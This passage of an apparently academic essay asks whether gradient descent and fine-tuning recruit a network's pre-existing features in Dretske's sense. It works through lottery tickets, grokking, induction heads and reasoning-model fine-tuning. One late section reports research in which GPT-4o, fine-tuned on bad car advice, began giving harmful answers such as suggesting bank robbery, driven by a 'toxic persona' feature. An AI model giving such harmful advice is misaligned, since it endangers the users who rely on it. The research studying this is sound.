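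When the weights barely move, the output's slope with respect to each weight barely changes. The output is then approximately its starting value plus the sum of each weight's change times its starting slope. Because the starting slopes are fixed, lazy training resembles fitting readouts to frozen features. But most of these slopes are not the activations of any unit. In the example, half of the output's rise came from the change in v and half from the change in w1, so a 0.05% change in the feature mattered as much as the change in its readout. It is therefore hard to say which internal state, if any, lazy training recruits.

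On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, one wide network classified 91.0% of test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 56.7% after lazy training. Another classified 89.7% and 61.7% correctly. Fixed features account for only part of these gaps, because the lazy networks also got only 55.0% and 61.0% of their own training pictures right. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a numerical problem that makes some parts of the fit extremely slow. They also cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4% and a random-feature method that reached 84.2%.

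The networks that learned features beat that last figure by 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points. Feature learning may not account for the whole gap, because the random-feature method didn't train on altered copies of the pictures, as image networks commonly do. Still, fixed features can account for much of the accuracy on easy pictures, and the best networks did better by changing theirs. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks become lazy as their width grows without limit, but say that the wide networks that perform well are far from that limit. Someone who holds the priority reading could therefore accept that many random-feature classifiers represent things, but would have more trouble saying the same of the networks people want to use.

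### Choosing weights without changing them

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each weight in a random network a score and switched off all but the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent changed only the scores, not the weights.

A weight's score rises when its contribution would push the next unit in the direction that reduces the error. In the camera network, for example, the output weight was 0.4 and its slope was −0.282. With a step size of 0.1, its score would rise by 0.1 × 0.282 × 0.4, or about 0.011. A weight of −0.4 would have pushed the output the wrong way, and its score would have fallen. Weights that are switched off still have their scores updated, so they can be switched on again.

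Ramanujan and colleagues used 30% of the weights in a large random network to classify 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly. An ordinary trained network with about as many weights as that subset did equally well, although training all the weights of the large network gave 78.1%. The random weights had random signs but the same size within each layer. Accuracy fell to about 68% when they were drawn from a normal distribution instead.

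Training that only switches connections off can still build new indicators. It looks like strong evidence for recruitment because every weight existed before training, but the weights are not the indicators. Suppose a unit responds to the lamp with a weight of 0.1 and to the radio with a weight of 0.3. Switching off the radio connection turns this poor lamp detector into a perfect one without changing either weight. In a deep network, this also changes the inputs to later units, so switching connections off builds new features layer by layer.

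This experiment gives little support to the priority reading, although the perfect lamp detector was, in one sense, in the untrained network all along. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100, and Ramanujan's group expect a good subnetwork to exist because, with so many combinations, one is likely to resemble a trained network by chance. A big enough random network already contains a detector for almost anything in the same sense. But Dretske's C has to be a state that actually occurs and correlates with F, and the subnetwork's activations don't occur until something switches off the other connections.

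Training by selecting connections fits the contrastive reading better. One objection to treating gradient descent as selection was that there are no rival variants to select from. Here there are rivals, because each layer can use only a limited number of its connections, and the ones left out remain available. The contributions that decide which connections are used depend on the same gradients as ordinary training. But the procedure is artificial, and it doesn't show that training normally works by selecting connections, only that it can.

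### Lottery tickets

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether some of a network's starting weights are especially good for learning. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained again. Repeating this produced small networks, which they call winning tickets, that learned at least as well as the full network.

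In a network for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest error on held-out pictures 38% sooner than the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values, the smaller network took about 2.5 times as long to train as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. So the particular starting values mattered, not just the pattern of connections.

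Frankle and Carbin report that the winning weights moved further during training than the others did. The priority reading would be better supported if these weights had already been doing roughly the right thing, but they seem instead to have been good starting points for learning. In He and Wang's theory of modular addition, a unit gets this kind of head start when its waves happen to be well aligned.

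Ramanujan's group report that other researchers found some winning tickets perform better than chance before being trained themselves. But the weights to keep were chosen using a network that had already been trained. Information about the task can enter through this choice, much as it does when the scores switch connections off, so the result is not clear evidence that the weights indicated anything before training.

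The claim about starting values also has limits. A widely used image network with up to 80% of its weights removed trained just as well from new random values as from its original ones, which mattered only when the researchers removed more weights. In their deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets only when they used smaller steps, at least early in training. They also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training finds and trains a well-started subnetwork. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed scaling to larger networks as an open problem.

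### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have useful information that has little effect on its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such information in networks that relied on misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird. A network can therefore do well on these pictures by relying mostly on the background, but it will then often misclassify a bird on the other background, such as a duck in a forest.

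Kirichenko's group trained networks in the usual way, then replaced the last layer and froze the rest. They trained the new layer on a small set of examples in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the answer. The table gives each network's average accuracy and its accuracy on the group of examples where it was least accurate.

| Task | Misleading cue | Hardest group, before | Hardest group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
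| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences conflict | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The second stage closely resembles the rat's training in the Skinner box. The bird features already existed and stayed fixed, and the new last layer started with no connections to them. They gained control because they indicated the type of bird when the background features no longer did. On this evidence, the bird features satisfy all three readings with respect to the new last layer.

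However, the old readout already used the bird features to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network entirely on pictures whose backgrounds matched the birds. It got only 38.4% of the hardest group right, but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without any retraining. The background features had therefore outweighed the bird features in the readout. Retraining the readout is more like strengthening a weak contact in the sea slug than connecting a new wire.

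The bird networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features might have come from there. Kirichenko's group therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. During training, both halves always agreed with the label. When the halves disagreed in testing, the networks classified the pictures by the top half and got 0% of the hardest group right. But a simple classifier trained on the frozen features could identify the coat or dress with high accuracy.

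A new readout worked less well when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or 1. That supports the counterfactual reading, because a new readout could not give much control to information that the first stage had failed to extract. The car or truck was also easy to recover when as few as 1% of the training pictures had halves that disagreed.

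These results suggest that the harder of two properties may still be recoverable, which qualifies the finding of *What shapes feature representations?* that the easier one tends to dominate a network's activations. But they don't show that the coat and dress features developed without affecting the output, because a readout too weak to notice may have shaped them, as in Kunin and Marchetti's framework. In that case, the first stage of training was joint shaping, and only the second was recruitment. The rat's visual system also developed over time, and Dretske's example doesn't require that C never affected the rat's behavior during that development.

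Recruiting existing features also has limits. An ordinary ImageNet network tends to classify pictures by texture rather than shape when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. It classified such pictures by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without useful textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. Most of the shift towards shape seems to have required changing the features.

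### Cutting a network between layers

In their main experiment, Yosinski's group separated layers that had learned together. They trained an eight-layer network on 500 ImageNet classes, froze its first few layers, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and retrained them on the same images. The frozen features carried the same information as before. Good weights for the later layers existed, since the first round of training had found them.

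When Yosinski and colleagues froze only the first one or two layers, the new network did as well as the original. When they froze the first three, four, five or six, it did worse, and the drop was largest at four and five. Letting the early layers change too removed the drop. They conclude that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other in ways that the later layers could not relearn on their own.

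What a feature indicates therefore does not fully explain how it gained control. The early features indicated just as much the second time, but the connections they gained were less useful. The original connections depended on earlier versions of those features and on what the later layers were doing while the features changed. This is a problem for the contrastive reading of Dretske's condition if "C's indicating F" has to be the whole explanation, but it is compatible with a weaker version, on which indicating F made a difference alongside other causes.

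The result also reflects only what gradient descent found, and a better training method might have recovered the lost accuracy. Each network took more than nine days to train in 2014, so there were few repetitions. Accuracy dropped only slightly when just the last one or two layers had to start again, which makes the result for last-layer retraining less surprising, since a single readout layer has little to relearn.

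### Sending errors back through random weights

Backpropagation uses a feature's readout to work out how the feature should change, which is one of the two dependencies in joint shaping. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) removed this dependency in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*. They were interested in how brains might learn, since a nerve cell probably has no access to the strengths of all the connections further along. Their method, feedback alignment, sends each error back through a separate set of fixed random weights instead of through the readouts.

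The worked example makes the difference easy to see. With no radio, and with b as the fixed feedback weight, the rates become:

- v changes at w1(1 − v·w1)
- w1 changes at b(1 − v·w1)

Backpropagation uses v in the second rate, where feedback alignment uses b. If v and w1 both start at zero, neither changes under backpropagation. Under feedback alignment with b = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step raises w1 to 0.1 and leaves v at zero, and the second step raises v to 0.01. Training ends with w1 at about 1.26 and v at about 0.79.

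This feature indicates the lamp before it has any influence on the output, and it gains that influence because it indicates the lamp. It therefore satisfies the priority reading even though training built it from nothing, so a feature can be both built by training and recruited for what it indicates. The difficult case for the priority reading is a feature that training builds through its influence on the output.

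Feedback alignment can also fix the problem with signs. Suppose v starts at −0.2 and w1 at zero. Under backpropagation, this negative readout would again reverse the feature. With feedback alignment and b = 1, the feature still rises with the lamp, and the readout climbs from −0.2 through zero to about 0.73. What the feature indicates then explains the readout's final sign. But the feature's sign still depends on which sign b happens to have, and the size of its changes still depends on the readout through the remaining error, so the separation isn't complete.

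Lillicrap and colleagues found the same adjustment in larger networks. At first, the changes that the random feedback weights produced in the hidden units were at about 90 degrees to those backpropagation would have made, so they didn't help. The angle soon shrank, and since the feedback weights were fixed, the forward weights must have adapted to them. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of test pictures and backpropagation 2.4%, averaged over 20 runs each.

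They also trained only the output weights on a simpler task, in which a network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden units had to learn a linear function. The error hardly fell, but this is weaker evidence against frozen features than it seems. On average, the best readout from 20 random weighted sums of 30 independent inputs can remove two-thirds of the squared error, so the hidden units probably contained much of the needed information. The readout learned slowly because the hidden units' starting weights were so small.

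A later version of the method sends the errors directly from the output to each hidden layer. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train networks with all weights starting at zero, so at first no feature indicated anything or affected the output. On handwritten digits and CIFAR pictures, this version did almost as well as backpropagation in networks without convolutional layers.

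The original form of feedback alignment works less well in deeper networks. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) reports that a five-layer network trained this way on handwritten digits learned poorly when it saw the examples one at a time. A small network can evidently learn good features without using their readouts to guide them. Deeper networks may find it much harder to learn without that guidance, which would make it harder to treat a feature's dependence on its own influence as a mere detail of the training method.

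## When information and its use appear during training

Feedback alignment can build a feature before anything uses it, but engineers normally train networks by backpropagation. To find out when information and its use appear under backpropagation, researchers study checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, they train a new probe to measure the information in the activations and intervene on the activations to measure whether the network uses it. Over training, either measure may rise first, or both may rise together.

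### What the two curves can show

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information would be useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple readout couldn't extract it. A rat's brain might carry easily readable details of a maze's walls that don't help the rat find the food.

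Probes mostly test how easily information can be read from a network. The pixels of a photograph already carry the information that it shows a cat, so saying that information came before its use has to mean that it became easy to read before the network used it. Because researchers train the probe separately from the network, it may also pick up information that makes no difference to the output, such as whether the word a language model has just read contains a "q".

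Neither curve normally starts at zero. Random initial readouts give almost every unit some influence, so changing a unit's activation before training usually shifts the output slightly. Taken literally, the priority reading therefore excludes almost every feature of an ordinary network, which can be established without checkpoints. It is more useful to ask whether the information grew before the network came to rely on it.

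Even then, the order of the curves can mislead. The three-weight network was trained from two starting points. In the first, the feature carried some information about the lamp but had no readout. In the second, it had a readout of 0.1 but carried no information. For each start, the table shows how much of the lamp signal's variance the feature captures and how far the output follows the lamp, where 100% is correct.

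| Time | Information first: feature | Information first: output | Use first: feature | Use first: output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 21% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 59% | 11% | 55% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 45% | 90% | 43% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 98% | 83% |

From either starting point, the feature improves fastest between times 1 and 2, and the output between times 3 and 4. A researcher with only these five checkpoints would probably conclude in both cases that the information came first. But in the second case, the feature came to track the lamp only because it already had a readout.

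A better test is to raise the feature by a fixed amount and see how far the output moves, which measures the readout alone. This test distinguishes the two starts at time 0, when the readouts are 0 and 0.1, but not by time 2, when both are about 0.31. So a study's finding that information rises before behaviour changes is weak evidence for the priority reading, unless the study also measured the readout very early in training.

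### A network that learns to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to do modular addition with the numbers 0 to 112. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

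The finished network placed the numbers on circles and added them by rotation, using five main frequencies. When Nanda's group removed any one of the five from the output, the error rose considerably. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved the network's performance.

They then applied two measures to earlier stages of training. For the first, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, to see how well the circles worked alone. For the second, they removed only those five and measured the error on the training pairs, to see how much the network relied on circles for answers it could also have memorised.

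Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, and the circles alone began to give better answers. The ordinary test error stayed flat during these roughly 8,000 epochs of internal change. It fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

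This is good evidence that internal change came before the change in behaviour, but not that information came before use. Nanda's group applied both measures to the network's output, which depends on the features and their readouts together, much as v·w1 does in the three-weight network. Either clearer circles or stronger readouts could have produced the gradual improvement. The second measure also shows that the network already relied on the circles for its training pairs thousands of epochs before the jump. The result is consistent with information and use growing together, but more frequent checkpoints wouldn't show whether they did, because the measures combine the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes test accuracy as staying low until the circular features are present and connect strongly enough to the output.

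The network's first layer of weights contained six frequencies, but later parts made significant use of only five, so the sixth carried information that the network did not significantly use.

These measures also depend on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If the network had relied on a different frequency at epoch 3,000 and later dropped it, a measure built around the final five frequencies could have missed it. This could happen because circles compete during training, as in the experiments by Ding's group.

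### Holding part of a network fixed

Suppose a text mentions someone called Ada Quill. If "Ada" appears again later, "Quill" is a good guess for the next word. Transformers can make this guess using two attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in a text to another. A head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Quill" is marked with "Ada". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds an earlier word whose mark matches the current word and copies the earlier word to the output. When the current word is "Ada", it copies "Quill".

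The marks indicate which word came before. An induction head needs them to work, but they seem useless for this job until some head uses them.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in a two-layer transformer. Each input sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the network had to give. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right about half the time, and then its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

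Singh's group held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learned. The jump normally took about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied perfect marks from the start, it took about 75,000. When they also supplied the matching, the network only had to learn to copy the label, and the error fell smoothly with no plateau. When they supplied only the copying, there was a short plateau and then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations. They conclude that marking, matching and copying delay one another.

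A simple version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose the output is a·b·c and should be 1. Then a grows at a rate of b·c·(1 − a·b·c). If all three numbers start at 0.1, the initial rate is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the initial rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast.

A network given perfect marks starts in the same position as Dretske's rat, which already had its lamp detector when training began. The network learned much faster with these marks, which suggests that ordinary training did not start from anything like that position, and that information and use grew together. This is better evidence than checkpoints can provide, because Singh and colleagues changed the training itself. When they instead replaced parts of checkpoints from ordinary training with perfect versions, even copying seemed to develop in a sudden jump, although it developed smoothly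 when the network learned it alone.

Another experiment by Singh's group suggests that the second layer also influenced how the first layer stored its marks. The group trained three networks from different random starts, froze each one's trained first layer, and trained a new second layer on top. Each new second layer started with network 1's initial second-layer weights. It learned much faster on network 1's first layer than on the other two, although all three networks had learned the task.

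The two layers of network 1 started with independent random weights, so there was no reason for them to suit each other. If the finished first layer suited the second layer's starting weights, the fit must have developed while they trained together. Network 1 may instead just have had a better first layer, which is hard to rule out with three networks. As in the experiment by Yosinski's group, what the frozen features indicated did not fully determine how easily they gained control.

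Singh's group also found that an intervention can fail to reveal that a network uses a component. The network had eight heads in its second layer, and switching off any one of them hardly affected accuracy. Switching off the most important one lowered it by only about one percentage point, because the others compensated. Yet with the other seven switched off, the network still got 98% right.

They also found that something close to use came first. Early in training, the first-layer heads helped reduce the error by affecting the output directly. By the end, they affected it almost entirely through the second layer. So these heads had some control over the output before the induction heads formed, although it isn't clear how much they indicated about the previous item then.

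### Following features through a language model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so researchers look for them automatically, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders to identify when particular concepts emerge, and found clear thresholds in training time and model size. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two lists of features, without matching the features on one list to those on the other.

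A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for several checkpoints together. For a given piece of text, each feature has a single activation, calculated from all the checkpoints, but a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction measures how strongly the feature is present there. A penalty during the crosscoder's training pushes the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help rebuild the model's activations.

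In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on two language models from the Pythia family, using 32 of each model's 154 public checkpoints, from before the first training step to step 143,000. Some features were present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models had mainly learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow which.

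In the larger model, most features that respond to the previous word appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is the clearest example here of information appearing before a use of it, and the gap is wide enough to see in the checkpoints.

The early features may already have had another use. After "front", the word "of" is much more likely if the word before was "in", so tracking previous words helps a model predict ordinary text well before it has any induction heads. In Singh's task, the previous item was useful mainly for induction. If this explanation is right, joint shaping may have built previous-word features for this kind of prediction, and training then recruited them for induction. That recruitment would satisfy the priority reading with respect to induction. Ge and colleagues did not test this explanation,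 and the timing alone doesn't establish it.

The result also depends on what counts as the same feature. A crosscoder treats two features at different checkpoints as one if they respond to the same pieces of text, even if their directions differ. Around step 1,000, most features' directions turned by almost 90 degrees, so matching features by direction would make it look as if new features had replaced the old ones. After that, the directions changed more gradually.

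Ge and colleagues give reasons to trust their matches. If a crosscoder merged unrelated features, it would rebuild the activations badly, and the merged features would be hard to interpret. Splitting one feature in two would waste space on the list, though they occasionally saw this among very active features. They also trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the feature's strength rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

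These checks support using a feature's strength to measure how readable it is, but a difficulty remains for Dretske's condition. Suppose a direction follows plural subjects loosely at step 1,000 and closely at step 10,000. A crosscoder can describe this as one plural feature getting stronger, or as a crude feature fading while a precise one replaces it. Because each feature has almost the same pattern of activity throughout, the crosscoder can't easily describe one feature becoming more accurate, which is often what joint shaping consists of.

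Tracing a feature back through small changes would avoid this, but it requires closely spaced checkpoints. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 during the period when most features start to form, so a feature and its readout could both develop between two consecutive checkpoints.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study when features affect a model's output. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm subject–verb agreement at each of three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In a Pythia model, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had 2% of its effect after training on 1 billion tokens (words or word pieces), 68% after 4 billion and 30% after 286 billion. The shares for a "man" feature were 52%, 1% and 46%, so the model almost stopped relying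 on it and later relied on it again.

These shares measure use, not how much information the features carried. The first two checkpoints are also roughly 1,500 training steps apart, too far to show whether information or use came first. However, Bayazit's group found that a model's internals can keep changing after its behaviour settles. In the model OLMo, accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after training on 33 billion words and word pieces, but activations were still changing at 3 trillion.

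### Sensitivity before information

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) took a measurement closer to the readout in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. At 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, they trained probes for 12 properties, such as a word's part of speech. They then calculated how sensitive the model's error was to small changes in its activations, and how much of that sensitivity lay along the directions the probes used. They subtracted the result for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels.

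In the three-weight network, the error's slope with respect to the feature is −v·(f − v·h), where v is the readout and f − v·h is the remaining error. The slope can be large even when the feature indicates nothing, and it is zero without a readout, however much the feature indicates. An early peak in sensitivity is therefore roughly what we should expect if readouts are in place before the features carry much information.

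Wang's group found that sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This is the best evidence here for use coming first, but it is weak. Wang and colleagues warn against treating sensitivity as evidence that a model uses a property, and the result depends on how they date the change in sensitivity. Dating it by the highest peak instead of the first puts it before the steepest rise for 8 properties in the smaller model and 7 in the larger. Dating it by the point where half of the total sensitivity had accumulated does so for only 4 in each model.

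They also compared both measures with behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in the smaller model, the probe's score rose fastest around step 297, sensitivity first peaked around step 357, and accuracy rose fastest around step 1,414. The gap between 297 and 357 is too small to mean much, because each checkpoint comes after about twice as many steps as the one before. The gap between 357 and 1,414 is about two checkpoints, so the information probably became readable before the model's answers improved much. But the three-weight network produced the same delay from both starts, including the one in which the readout came first.

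## Whether fine-tuning reuses features that a model already has

Engineers first train a language model at length on text, which is called pretraining. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning also uses gradient descent, but it starts from a model whose activations already carry information about grammar, topic and tone. The model is therefore much like the rat on its first day in the Skinner box, which already has many indicators when it starts to learn something new.

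The resemblance is closest if fine-tuning changes only the readout. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised model of this kind, in which frozen features identify the hidden category that a text belongs to. If the features for different categories don't overlap, a step of gradient descent changes the predictions for each category in proportion to how often the category comes up and how far the current predictions are from the new targets. A feature then gains influence over a new output because of the category it indicates. But engineers often let fine-tuning change every weight, so we need experiments to find out how much it reuses existing features.

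### A direction that gained a new effect

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. It often stops partway, writes "Wait", and tries another approach, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where backtracking comes from in a reasoning model made by fine-tuning a base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

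They collected 300 samples of the reasoning model's written reasoning and had another language model mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average of these activations to get a direction. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to a model's activations while it writes.

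Steering with the base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as steering with its own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. So something like this direction existed before fine-tuning but affected backtracking only afterward, as the priority reading requires.

It is less clear what the direction indicates. It doesn't simply raise the probability of words like "wait". When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, it was active through much of the text and matched backtracking poorly. Unless we can identify a condition F that the direction tracks, we can't say that fine-tuning recruited it for indicating F. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model.

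### Skills and when to use them

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models already have the skills that reasoning models use. They built hybrids from nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers then steered the base model towards that kind of step.

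The hybrids worked well for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that earn rewards. On average, these hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. They did badly for models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation. Venhoff's group puts the average recovery there at 11%, although the twelve results in its table average nearer 8%. For example, these are the results for two pairs of the largest models on school mathematics problems:

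| How engineers trained the reasoning model | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |

In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the steering vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than their base models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds or changes skills. They acknowledge that their method may just be worse at finding the skills in distilled models.

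In Dretske's terms, a skill is closer to M than to C. The rat could already press a lever, and training determined when it did. The experiment is good evidence that some base models could already take the steps. But to show that training recruited an existing C, we would need to find a state in the base model that already indicated when to check a result. The hybrid's classifier gets this information from the *reasoning* model, so the experiment is little evidence that those base models already had it.

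Ward's group studied one of the distilled pairs, and that pair's hybrid recovered essentially nothing. This suggests that distillation built or changed much of what the old direction now causes. Dretske's condition allows for that, because an old C can come to cause a new M.

In another case, the base model already had the whole path from information to output. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models sentences placing objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic.

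Prakash's group found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the whole model. Some carry information about the position of the right object in the text, and others use it to fetch the object's name. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone reached 88% or 89% of the full models' accuracy. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72 and did the same jobs. Copying the outputs of the name-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the arithmetic model's level.

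This is strong evidence of reuse, but fine-tuning strengthened an existing link here rather than creating one. It is also unclear what the strengthening was for. The arithmetic training contained no boxes, so helping to find the apple can't be why the heads gained influence. Perhaps the heads track which item goes with which label in any text, and arithmetic needs that too, but Prakash and colleagues did not test this.

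### Features for playing a villain

Fine-tuning can also increase how active a feature is without giving it a new effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, it began to give harmful answers on other subjects too. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice did not give harmful answers like this.

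The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to analyze GPT-4o's activations, and looked for the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced harmful answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers.

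The crucial test is whether steering the original model changes its behavior. In Ward's experiment it did not, so fine-tuning must have created or greatly strengthened the link to backtracking. The toxic persona feature was already linked to harmful answers before GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, and fine-tuning made the feature more active. Fine-tuning therefore reused the feature but did not recruit it in Dretske's sense, just as training would not recruit the rat's C if C already caused lever-pressing and training only made C occur more often.

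Wang and Dupré la Tour's group suggest that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many different characters, and that fine-tuning amplifies the villains because they are likely to give bad advice. On this explanation, training strengthens the villain feature because of its effect on the answer. The feature need not indicate anything about the question, which may come from an ordinary user. If its function is still to indicate that a villain is speaking, it is active in error at first, but it becomes correct once it has led the model to write like a villain.

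The autoencoder was trained on activations from pretraining text, so it would probably have missed any feature that the bad advice created. The study therefore can't rule out that fine-tuning also built new features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers harmful. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources of the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination, which is consistent with the features having formed in pretraining.

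### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning may damage the good features it starts with. Suppose a pretrained feature counts how many of two lamps are lit, so that h = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are each 1 if that lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The new task is to output this count, but the second lamp is always off during fine-tuning.

If we freeze the feature, its readout v goes to 1 and the count is right for both lamps. If we train everything and start v at 0, the feature's weight for the first lamp grows along with v. Its weight for the second lamp stays at 1, because that lamp is always off during training and contributes nothing to the gradient. The first weight squared minus v squared stays at its starting value of 1, and training stops when the product of the first weight and v is 1, which gives a first weight of 1.27 and a readout of 0.79. The output is then right for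 the first lamp but only 0.79 for the second. If v starts at 2 instead, the output for the second lamp ends at about 1.82.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved that fine-tuning can distort a model's existing features in a broad class of two-layer linear networks, and tested this on ten image datasets. On test images similar to the training images, models with every weight fine-tuned reached 85% accuracy, while models with frozen features and a new trained readout reached 83%. On images from different sources, full fine-tuning gave 59% and frozen features gave 66%.

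Kumar's group largely prevented the damage by fitting the readout first and then training all the weights. This changed the features between 10 and 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. On the unfamiliar pictures, accuracy was about 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and on the familiar ones it was 1 point higher. In the lamp example, v is already 1 when we unfreeze the feature, so there is no error left to change the feature.

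The feature in the lamp example still passes the recruitment condition because it gained its readout by indicating lamps. But the learning that recruited it also made it a worse indicator of the second lamp, by an amount that depended on the readout's starting value. So joint shaping can occur even when the indicators came first. It may matter less for language models, which usually start fine-tuning with their old readouts rather than random new ones.

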